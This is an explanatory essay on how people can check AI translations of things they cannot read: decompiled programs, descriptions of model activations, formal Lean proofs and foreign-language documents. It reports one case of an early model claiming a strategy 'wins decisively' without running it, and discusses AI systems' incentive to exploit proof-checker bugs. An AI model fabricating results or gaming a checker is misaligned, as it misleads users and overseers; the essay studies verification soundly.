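# Checking AI translations of artifacts people cannot read for themselves

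## Four kinds of artifact that people read through AI

AI systems translate between human languages, turn compiled programs back into source code, describe the internal states of neural networks in English, and convert mathematics between ordinary prose and formal languages that a computer can check. In each case, a person has an object they cannot read, the *source artifact*, and receives a text they can read, the *translation*. They then use the translation to decide something, such as whether a program is malicious, whether a model is fit for release, whether a theorem holds, or whether to keep taking a medicine.

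A translation is *faithful* if it preserves what the reader needs from the source artifact and adds nothing false. Someone who cannot read the source cannot settle whether a translation is faithful by reading it more carefully, because they cannot compare the two. If someone who knows no Chinese gets a smooth English version of a Chinese contract, they can infer little more from the smoothness than that the software writes good English.

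How readers can check a translation without reading the artifact depends on the artifact. They can run a program without understanding it, and they can have a machine verify a formal proof. The internal state of a neural network comes with the text the network was processing at the time, but a letter in an unfamiliar language often comes with nothing else that would help them check the translation.

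### Compiled programs

Programmers write source code partly for each other, with names and comments that explain what the code is for. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and the file that holds those instructions is a *binary*. Take a small function in the language C:

```
/* money left after the monthly fee */
int balance_after_fee(int balance, int fee) {
    return balance - fee;
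}
```

The processor only needs to know which two numbers to subtract. The comment disappears in compiling, and so do the names, if the developer strips them out before shipping the program. A *decompiler*, a tool that turns machine code back into source code, might return this:

```
int FUN_00401000(int a1, int a2) {
    return a1 - a2;
}
```

The function's new name is just its address in memory. Even the type `int`, a whole number that may be negative, is a guess, because common processors use the same subtraction instruction whether or not the numbers can be negative. Larger programs lose more information when compiled. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) describes how compilers flatten loops and conditionals into jumps, and how optimization makes the binary even harder to match to the source. In an example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), a decompiler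 built on a large language model (LLM) recovered a loop correctly but replaced the program's own data types, `Table` and `Entry`, with a generic structure named `_glist`.

Language models are good at filling such gaps with something plausible. Given the bare subtraction above, a model might suggest `remaining_stock(int stock, int sold)`. That is easier to read than `FUN_00401000`, but it mislabels a banking function as an inventory function. The two versions compile to the same instructions, so running them side by side will never expose the mistake. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that counts a decompilation as perfect when the recovered source compiles to a byte-equivalent binary, and the inventory function could meet even that standard.

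Different source programs can compile to the same binary. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on decompiling with neural networks, notes that different choices of type can produce identical code. A decompiler can therefore reconstruct a possible source but cannot determine which source was the original. Wrong names are a less serious risk than wrong behavior. In *SoK*, a review of source recovery by LLMs, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn of code that looks flawless but behaves subtly differently from the binary.

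People still act on this output because they often have nothing else. Security analysts read decompiled code to work out what malware does, or to look for vulnerabilities in software whose source code is private. Decompilers date from the 1960s, but according to Abusabha and Hwang, researchers began to treat decompilation as a translation task for neural networks only in 2018. Of the 116 machine-learning studies whose evaluations Shimane and colleagues examined, 89 supported their claims by matching the output item by item against a reference, such as the original names or source code. An analyst with an unknown binary has no such reference, so the published evidence for the newer methods is of limited help.

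### Activations

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, which the next layer takes as input. This list is an *activation*, and it represents the model's internal state at one point in its computation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses activations from a single token position at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A person can't interpret the raw numbers, but they matter because they can carry information that never appears in the model's written output.

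One way to read that information is a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a pair of models in which one describes an activation in text and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the activation at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended with "a starving rabbit."

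The same description quoted a phrase about "wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer," which appears nowhere in the prompt. This is a *confabulation*, a specific, fluent claim that nothing in the source artifact supports. Anyone can catch this one by reading the prompt. The claim about the rabbit is harder to check because it concerns what the model had represented internally, which no document records. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, acknowledges that claims about a model's reasoning could also be invented. The researchers generally read the descriptions for recurring themes and seek other evidence before relying on a single claim.

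Anthropic already uses these descriptions when it assesses models for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a coding session in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two candidate strategies, and told the user that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had not run either one. The NLA descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session." The model had no way to run code in the session, so the transcript was enough to show that the claim was false. The descriptions added evidence, which the transcript can't confirm, that the model internally represented the claim as false. That would make the claim a fabrication rather than a slip.

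Demand for such readings is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work, including investigating incidents in which models misbehaved, partly out of concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Formal proofs

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave routine steps for the reader to fill in. A proof in a formal language such as Lean leaves no gaps. A formal text has a *statement*, which gives the exact claim, and a *proof*, which derives the statement step by step. A *proof checker* is a small program that checks that every step follows the rules of the logic. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use, no matter how long the proof is or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

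Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, uses a small example about whole numbers. In English: if *a* and *c* are odd, then *ab* + *bc* is even for every *b*. In Lean the conclusion reads

```
forall b : Int, even (a * b + b * c)
```

If an AI system writes `exists` instead of `forall`, the statement then means only that *some* number *b* makes the sum even, which is trivial because zero does. The proof checker will accept a proof of this as readily as a proof of the intended statement, because it has no access to what the mathematician meant.

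Autoformalization turns prose into formal language, and *informalization* gives a plain-language account of a formal statement. With informalization, the formal text is the source artifact and the prose is the translation, as in the other cases. With autoformalization, the person understands the original but can't read the AI's output. *LeanSide* (2026) notes that proof systems such as Lean have a steep learning curve and demand much finer steps than ordinary mathematical writing does. So the person usually needs the formal statement translated back into prose, and if an LLM does that as well, either translation can change the meaning. Ranta proposes informalizing by fixed rules because an LLM can hallucinate when translating back.

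A line-by-line comparison of the prose with the Lean would not be a fair test either, because sound formalizations change definitions, split arguments and add lemmas that are not in the source. A discrepancy might be an error or good practice, and it takes some expertise to tell which. Khaitan, Ortega and Kontorovich (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, collected 4,076 audited differences between informal sources and their formalizations from 832 Lean projects.

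Errors of the `exists` kind are common enough to worry the people who build these systems. In a pilot for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of the formalizations that a leading system produced from graduate-level analysis differed from the original meaning in at least one way. The instructions for the AI translator in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) call a statement that compiles but means the wrong thing "the #1 failure mode," and tell the model to leave a hard proof unfinished rather than alter the statement to make it provable.

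None of this has slowed the use of AI for formal mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, during testing before the November release, the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That theorem is short to state, but when a theorem's statement depends on pages of specialist definitions, a reader also has to trust the translation of those definitions.

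### Foreign-language records

The fourth and familiar kind is text in a language the reader doesn't know, such as a medical instruction, a contract or a message. A modern machine translation system writes its output piece by piece, at each step favouring a continuation that fits both the source and the words already written. Because it was trained on an enormous amount of competent writing in the target language, it still produces a grammatical sentence when it stops following the source. Readers therefore mostly no longer see the broken phrasing that might once have made them suspicious.

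*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions. One instruction told the patient to hold the kidney medicine until they could speak with their kidney doctor, but the Chinese version told them to *keep taking* it until then. The error probably arose because "hold" can mean either in English. A patient who reads only Chinese would find nothing odd in the sentence. Most of the translations in the test were acceptable, which makes the bad one more dangerous because good experience builds trust. Deng and colleagues cite research suggesting that fluent but inadequate translations do not reduce people's trust in a system. They also describe a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them."

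Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States. Most turned to professional interpreters first. Some used Google Translate when no interpreter was available, and a family physician described doing so on early-morning rounds "out of sheer desperation." Several decided based on the stakes. They might take a medical history through the software, but they would call an interpreter before asking for consent. Translation software has improved since those interviews, but a clinician who can't read the output still can't check it directly.

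### Ways to check, and ways to score a check

A *direct test* compares the translation with the artifact itself, for example by running the original program and the recovered one on the same input. When no direct test exists, or when it doesn't settle everything, four other kinds of check are available. In a *spot check*, an expert who can read the artifact examines a sample of passages. A *round trip* translates the artifact into readable form and back, then compares the result with the original. With *independent translators*, a second person or system translates the same artifact, and the checker looks for disagreements. *Consistency probes* are sets of questions whose answers must agree if the translation is faithful.

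All of these miss some errors and raise some false alarms, so it helps to measure how well a given check does. Suppose software has translated 100 sentences, 10 of the translations are wrong, and a check flags 12 sentences as suspect.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct translations | 4 | 86 | 90 |

*Recall* is the share of wrong translations that the check flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flags that point to a real error, here 8 of 12, or about 67%. A *false alarm* is a flag on a correct translation. The check raises 4 false alarms on 90 correctly translated sentences, a rate of about 4.4%.

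The column of passed sentences matters most to someone who has to accept or reject a translation. Before the check, any given sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong. Of the 88 sentences that passed, 2 are wrong, so a pass lowers that chance to a little over 2%.

Precision also depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same check, with the same recall and false alarm rate, is applied to 1,000 sentences of which only 10 are wrong, it still flags 8 of the errors but also raises 44 false alarms. Precision drops from 67% to about 15%. A reader who has to review 52 flags to find 8 errors may well stop reviewing them.

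Many checks give each sentence a suspicion score instead of simply flagging it, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a sentence counts as suspect. The *AUC* (area under the curve, named after a graph used to compute it) measures how well such a check works without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong translation gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The 10 wrong and 90 correct sentences in the table's example form 900 pairs of one wrong and one correct sentence. If the wrong sentence scores higher in 810 of those pairs and lower in the rest, the AUC is 0.9. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and an AUC of 1 means that every wrong sentence scored higher than every correct one.

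## Deciding what a correct translation must preserve

Recall, precision and AUC can be calculated only after someone has sorted the translations into right and wrong ones, which requires a standard. So the first step is to write down what has to be true of the translation for the decision at hand. A patient going home with kidney medicine needs to know which drug it is, whether to take it, and what would change that. The politeness of the original doesn't matter to the patient, but it may matter more than anything else to a diplomat reading a foreign minister's letter.

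### The standard for each artifact

The usual standard for a program is that the recovered source, once compiled, does what the binary does on the same input. This leaves open which inputs and which kinds of behavior have to match. Suppose a binary copies a user's name into a space of 64 characters without checking that the name fits, and an AI decompiler adds the check because careful code usually has one. The new program matches the original on every name that fits. Someone replacing lost source code might be happy with the added check, but it hides the flaw from someone looking for vulnerabilities. Their standard has to cover oversized and malformed input, and a malware analyst's has to cover the files the program opens and the servers it contacts.

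Logical equivalence, meaning that the formal statement and the intended one each imply the other, is too weak a standard for a correct translation. Any two theorems imply each other, because each can be proved without assuming the other. By this standard, "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. In the example about odd numbers, the correct version with `forall` and the mistaken version with `exists` are both theorems, so a proof checker would accept a proof that they are equivalent. A usable standard has to compare the statements part by part, requiring the same objects, assumptions, uses of "for every" and "there exists," and conclusion, as well as definitions that mean what the mathematician meant. Equivalence is still useful within a part, since it shouldn't matter whether a definition of "even" refers to multiples of 2 or to leaving no remainder on division by 2.

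A translation of a record has to make the same claims as the original and preserve who did what to whom, whether it happened, and whether the speaker was asserting it, denying it or asking about it.

People disagree about what a correct description of an activation must preserve. For Claude's activation at the end of the line about the carrot, one standard would require the description to be true of the input, which was the first line of a couplet. A second would require it to be true of the model's state, so that it mentions "rabbit" only if the activation carries information about a rabbit. A third would require it to capture the activation's causal role by identifying what made the model end its next line with "rabbit." A description can meet the second standard but not the third, because an activation may carry information that later layers never use. Such a description would mislead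 anyone who used it to explain the output. One criticism of NLAs is that they identify a state without explaining it.

This choice affects whether the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", from the Mythos 5.1 coding session, supports a charge of fabrication. The phrase accurately describes the input regardless of what the model represented, so it supports the charge only if it also accurately describes the model's state.

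### Errors and legitimate variation

Many sentences have several acceptable translations, as Deng and colleagues point out, and some have none that fully captures the meaning. How much the wording of two translations differs is a poor guide to whether one of them is wrong. "Stop the kidney tablets until you have talked to your kidney doctor" and "Do not take your kidney medicine before speaking with the nephrologist" share few words, but a patient could safely act on either. Changing "stop" to "keep taking" alters very little of the text but reverses the instruction.

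The most obvious error is omission. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a blog post by an interpreter, describes a 2018 traffic stop in Pennsylvania in which Google Translate left some of a driver's long Spanish answers untranslated. Human interpreters omit things too. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-001592* (2026), a British asylum appeal, an interpreter had given the first judge only a partial, on-the-spot translation of an Iraqi arrest warrant. The judge wrote that the warrant did not state the crime, although it cited the articles of the penal code that the asylum seeker had allegedly broken. The Upper Tribunal set that decision aside.

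Additions are harder to notice. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, reports on another British asylum appeal, in which a witness wrote a letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to confirm that the two versions had the same meaning. The English letter still ended with the chatbot's offer to adapt it "to a formal affidavit format." The judge spotted the sentence, so it misled nobody, but it was still there after a bilingual check. A person who checks that everything in the Arabic appears in the English may miss an English sentence with no Arabic source. Finding additions requires tracing each English sentence back to the Arabic.

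Reversed polarity, as with the kidney medicine, turns a "no" into a "yes." A similar error turns a question into a statement. *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) describes an example from an AI transcript (not a translation) of a police interview. In the transcript, the suspect says "But I need to have an attorney here." The judge listened to the recording and heard "*Do* I need to have an attorney here?" American courts require a clear and unequivocal request for a lawyer, so the difference between the statement and the question mattered a great deal.

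A translation can also name the wrong person or use the wrong technical term. In Kansas in 2017, a state trooper asked through Google Translate whether he could search a driver's car. The translation used the Spanish verb *buscar* ("to look for"), which would suit a tourist asking about a lost car but does not clearly convey a police search. The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of drugs. A federal court suppressed the evidence because the driver's consent had not been clear enough, according to rpstranslations.

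All of these have counterparts in the other artifacts. A decompiler can drop a rarely used branch of a program, turn "if not authorized" into "if authorized," or subtract the balance from the fee. A formalization can lose or gain an assumption. Renaming a variable or replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop is normally only variation, unless the reader's decision depends on the name.

### An asylum claim and a pronoun

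A woman who had fled Afghanistan said in her US asylum interviews that she had gone through a particular event alone. Her written statement seemed to refer to others being with her, and a judge rejected her claim over the discrepancy. Mirkhail, a crisis translator, later reviewed the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we." Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* quotes this account from the news site Rest of World. Browning (2025), in the *Rutgers University Law Review*, tells what appears to be the same story but gives the language as Dari rather than Pashto. The AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* dates the case to June 2020 and attributes the denial to a US agency. The accounts agree that the pronoun was mistranslated and that the claim was denied.

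A general instruction to check that the meaning is the same might not have helped, since the statement still told much the same story. A more specific requirement would have:

> For every event, the English must have the same people taking part as the original, in the same number and the same roles.

A Pashto speaker working from that line would compare the pronouns one by one. Even an official who reads only English could use it to list who took part in each event according to the interview and according to the statement, find the mismatch, and send that one sentence to a translator before concluding that the applicant had changed her story.

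The same requirement applies to the case of a Spanish-speaking woman who called her father *mi jefe*, a colloquial expression that the software translated literally as "my boss." Browning reports that her asylum claim failed too, though it isn't clear how much the mistranslation contributed. In June 2023 the director of the office that runs the US immigration courts warned judges that services such as Google Translate were not accurate enough for official documents or sworn statements.

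Newer reports give less detail. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), quotes the Israeli military's rule that an Arabic speaker should check translations. It also quotes an intelligence officer who had nevertheless seen targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect translations. It does not include the mistranslated sentences, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of errors they contained. In November 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Enters Bhopal Rape Probe* (2026), police in the Indian city of Bhopal used ChatGPT to translate a Tanzanian student's allegations into Hindi. The reports did not mention whether anyone checked the translation.

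### Whether there is a single correct translation

A written requirement presupposes that there is a fact about what the original means. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that there is often no such fact. He imagined a linguist among people whose language has no known relation to any other. A rabbit runs past, and a local says "Gavagai." The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The locals agree when there is a rabbit and disagree when there isn't.

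But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the locals' answers fit all three translations equally well. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at part of one. The linguist could ask whether *this* gavagai is the same as *that* one, but would first need a translation of "same," and could read the local word as "belongs with" instead. A change in one dictionary entry makes up for a change in another. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree with each other. On his view, no further evidence could settle which manual is right, because there is no further fact to discover.

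Noam Chomsky objected that this is ordinary in science. Evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, and physicists don't infer that there are no physical facts. Quine answered that translation would stay open even if all the physical facts were known, but this persuades only those who already think meaning has to consist in such facts. Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), criticized the "gavagai" example. Suppose the locals see a brown rabbit with one white foot and refuse to call it a white gavagai. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, they should agree, because they can see a white rabbit part. The linguist can save the rabbit-part translation by reading "white" as "part of something white," but then needs similar repairs elsewhere, and each makes the translation manual worse at explaining how speakers combine their words. This seems a good reason to prefer "rabbit,"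 though a committed Quinean can still say that it only makes "rabbit" the more convenient choice.

Donald Davidson approached the linguist's problem differently in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). His interpreter starts by knowing which sentences speakers hold true, and in what circumstances. This depends on both what the speakers' words mean and what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which is to assume that the speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, and work out the meanings from there. The interpreter then looks for a finite set of rules that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true, including sentences nobody has uttered yet. This requirement rules out many translations that would fit a few occasions. Davidson accepted that several might survive, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit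 and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers.

By the principle of charity, a contradiction in a translated statement counts against the translation as well as the speaker. In the asylum case, the judge treated the contradiction as evidence about the woman alone. Charity helps less when the translation is coherent, because an AI translator can add coherence that the original lacks.

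### What fixes the meaning of each artifact

Programs avoid most of Quine's problem because the processor's specification determines what each instruction does, however anyone interprets it. A program's purpose can still be unclear, but the cause is lost evidence rather than indeterminacy. The programmer who chose the name `balance_after_fee` had a bank balance in mind, but the binary no longer shows it.

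Logic determines what follows from a formal statement, but not what the statement is about. In plane projective geometry, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The axioms and theorems all stay true if someone swaps "point" with "line" and "lies on" with "passes through," so a reader who had the meanings of "point" and "line" reversed would never encounter a false theorem. Mathematicians can accept this ambiguity. The more practical worry is a definition labeled `even` that defines something else, since a proof checker uses the definition, not the label.

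Bilingual speakers can check translations of records. People who know both Pashto and English can tell whether a sentence is about one person or several, and they can often ask its author. Quine would object that a bilingual person just carries one of the possible translation manuals in their head, but an asylum judge doesn't need to settle that. The difficulty is usually finding bilingual speakers. Browning describes a Brazilian asylum seeker, "Carlos," who could not read and spoke a regional dialect of Portuguese. Staff at his detention center knew only English and Spanish and used an AI tool, which translated the name of his home city, Belo Horizonte, as "beautiful horizon." Unless somebody records such a conversation, a later checker has no original to consult.

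Activations have neither a specification in English nor a community of speakers. In some ways researchers are better off than Quine's linguist, because they can read every number, change the numbers, and run the model again. Running the model shows exactly what the next layer will compute, but not which English words describe the activation. Since "grab it" rhymes with "rabbit," the activation at the end of that line might represent the animal, the word, the sound, or a plan to end the next line with "rabbit." On this prompt all of them occur together, much as rabbits and rabbit parts do. Other prompts can separate some of these, such as a line about lost keys that also ends in "grab it." Nobody knows how far such tests can narrow the possibilities, or whether there is always a single right answer. Charity is also awkward to apply, because it was meant for speakers with beliefs, and an investigator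 who suspects a model of deception can hardly start by assuming that it is sincere.

| Reader and decision | Requirement | Direct test available | What no direct test reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst looking for vulnerabilities in a binary | Same outputs, crashes, file access and network traffic, including on malformed input | Run both programs on the same inputs | Inputs nobody tries; the purpose of the code |
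| Mathematician relying on a formal theorem | Same objects, assumptions, quantifiers and conclusion, under the intended definitions | A proof checker, for the proof and for consequences the theorem should have | Whether the statement and definitions match what the mathematician meant |
| Official judging a witness statement | Same events, people, roles, denials and questions, and nothing without a counterpart in the original | None that the official can run alone; a bilingual reader has to compare the texts | What an ambiguous original meant, if its author can't explain |
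| Reviewer deciding whether a model represented its claim as false | True of the model's state, and of its effect on the output if the reviewer wants to explain the output | The prompt, for claims about the input; rerunning the model with altered activations, for claims about effects | Whether the English words are the right description of the state |

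## What a proof checker settles and what a person must still read

A proof checker gives the strongest result of the direct tests available for these artifacts. A checked theorem about whole numbers covers all of them, while running two programs side by side covers only the inputs someone tries. But the result applies to the formal text, and most readers want to know about the claim they had in mind when they asked for that text.

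### What acceptance establishes

The earlier theorem was that if *a* and *c* are odd, then *ab* + *bc* is even for every *b*. An AI system writes a proof in Lean, and Lean expands it into a fully explicit version in which every step names the rule it uses. The *kernel* is the part of Lean that checks this version. It uses the definition of "odd" to write *a* as 2*m* + 1 and *c* as 2*n* + 1, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers. It then confirms that *ab* + *bc* equals 2*b*(*m* + *n* + 1), using rules of arithmetic it has already accepted. That is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means in the file, so the kernel accepts the theorem. The kernel checks long proofs the same way, but they contain thousands of intermediate results (*lemmas*), and it has to accept each one before a later step can use it.

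If the proof checker works, a proof that Lean accepts shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms under the definitions in use. A reader who then believes the intended claim is trusting the checker, the axioms, the definitions, and the match between the formal statement and that claim. Software can do most of the work of verifying the checker and the axioms, but a person who reads Lean, or a good substitute for one, must check the definitions and the match.

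### The axioms and the checker

An AI system could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, in two lines:

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

Lean accepts both lines because users can add axioms. The command `#print axioms rh` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including `shortcut`. It also shows whether the proof uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. An ordinary Lean proof needs at most three standard axioms. Werner showed in a 1997 paper that ordinary set theory translates into a logic like Lean's, and that such a logic translates back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A mathematician who is comfortable with set theory therefore takes on little new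 risk by trusting Lean's logic.

The checker itself failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition, and a separate bug in the old nanoda let the same expression through. A fix for nanoda already existed, and Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

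Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the practice of double-checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past the main kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported something close to one. A cybersecurity AI system had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. People had gone looking for these bugs, and nobody had believed a false theorem because of them. Still, they suggest that the two programs usually have different bugs, so one can catch errors that the other misses.

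Lean now comes with several kernels, the programs that check proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the command `lake check --paranoid`, which exports a proof and runs it through the official kernel and four others inside a sandbox. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, along with a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's method can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner had AI translate it into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the Rust version follows the same method. This assurance is slightly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, but an error would do harm only if it survived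 both there and in several differently built programs.

AI systems have an incentive to look for such errors, since exploiting a bug may be easier than proving a hard theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this unprompted. With current tools, a wrong statement is a much more likely problem than a faulty kernel.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

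Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and an AI system writes both the program and its formal *specification*, the statement of what the program must guarantee. The specification says that each item in the output must be no larger than the next. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can satisfy this by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order. The checker will accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

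The specification has to require that the output be in order and contain each value exactly as many times as the input does. The more obvious repairs still allow wrong outputs. If the specification requires only an ordered output of the same length, the program can turn 3, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 0. If it also requires the same values, the program can return 1, 3, 3, which has the same values with different counts. Someone who thinks of sorting only as "putting things in order" could easily miss the need to match the counts, and the proof doesn't reveal the omission.

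In Amster and colleagues' tests on Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, all 182 defective examples passed verification. The benchmark's designers chose only defective examples that pass, so this result isn't an error rate.

Other sources give some idea of how often statements go wrong. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) collects specifications for programs that AI systems must write and prove correct. A manual check found about a tenth of its specifications too weak and a further sixth poorly translated. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that the code for around 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file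 is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated these main theorems, so the omissions aren't errors, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" would have been misled.

These figures and the earlier 19% from *The Faithfulness Gap* measure different things in different collections, so averaging them would mean little. They do suggest that an AI-written statement that nobody has read has a sizeable chance of being wrong, even if a machine has checked its proof.

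Some wrong statements give themselves away. Xena offers this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, `ℕ` includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement but never a proof of it. An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the AI system had excluded zero but written `n = 3` instead of `n ≥ 3`, it could have proved only that one case, which mathematicians settled centuries ago, and the checker would have accepted the proof.

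Reading the statement can also take much longer than its length suggests, because the definitions behind its words have to be read too. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement draws on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups among them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence that the exceptional groups are defined correctly, because if one were wrong, the list would probably be incomplete and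 the theorem false. It gives much less protection against a definition broad enough to include groups that don't belong.

### Reading a statement phrase by phrase

A careful reader can link each phrase of the ordinary statement to the piece of Lean that expresses it, and look for phrases on either side with no partner. Here is the result for the failed attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

| Ordinary statement | Lean | Same meaning? |
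|---|---|---|
| no *a*, *b*, *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* | `∀ a b c …, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | Yes |
| *n* is a whole number greater than 2 | `n : ℕ`, `n ≥ 3` | Yes |
| *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers | `a b c : ℕ` | No, `ℕ` includes zero |

A person reading the Lean line as a whole can easily miss the mistake in the last row, because the line looks much like the theorem.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can produce such tables. Four experts in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months on its test set, FaithAlign. The set contains 460 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, with 4,982 links between phrases. Each link is labeled faithful or unfaithful, and one side can be empty to record a condition that the formalization omitted or added. The experts labeled 750 links unfaithful.

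About a quarter of the links involve something outside the statement. In one example, a linear algebra textbook uses the letter **F** for either the real or the complex numbers, a convention it sets out elsewhere in the book. The formal version covered only the complex numbers. ProofNet, a widely used collection of formalized problems, published that version as the correct answer, and expert annotators flagged the mistake only when they prepared a corrected edition in 2026. Someone who compared the Lean code with the textbook sentence alone could not have noticed the mistake.

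The best of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was good at detecting whether a formalization had any defects, with an accuracy of 93.1% averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. It was much worse at identifying the defects. Its F1 score on that task, which combines precision and recall, was 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more. When an item had exactly two defects, the model usually found one and missed the other.

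So someone who uses a model this way should trust its verdict that a defect exists more than its list of defects. Repairing the reported defects and then accepting the statement is a bad plan, because another may well remain. Asking again is of limited help. On average, the eight models failed to find nearly two thirds of the defects in any of their three attempts.

Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from 146 items, which made 85 of them impossible to judge. Astra flagged only 28.2% of the 85 as impossible to judge and gave a verdict on the rest. With the missing context restored, it correctly judged both a faithful and an unfaithful reading in 96.9% of these cases. A reader should therefore give the model the book's definitions and conventions at the start, since it rarely flags that they are missing. Another approach, which claimcheck uses, is to have one model translate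 the formal statement into English and a second model compare that translation with the request.

### How the Riemann hypothesis was checked

The largest test of this came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, except the known zeros at the negative even numbers. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read in time to say whether it was right.

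The week before, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such release, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them within a day.

First, the statement was the right one. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.

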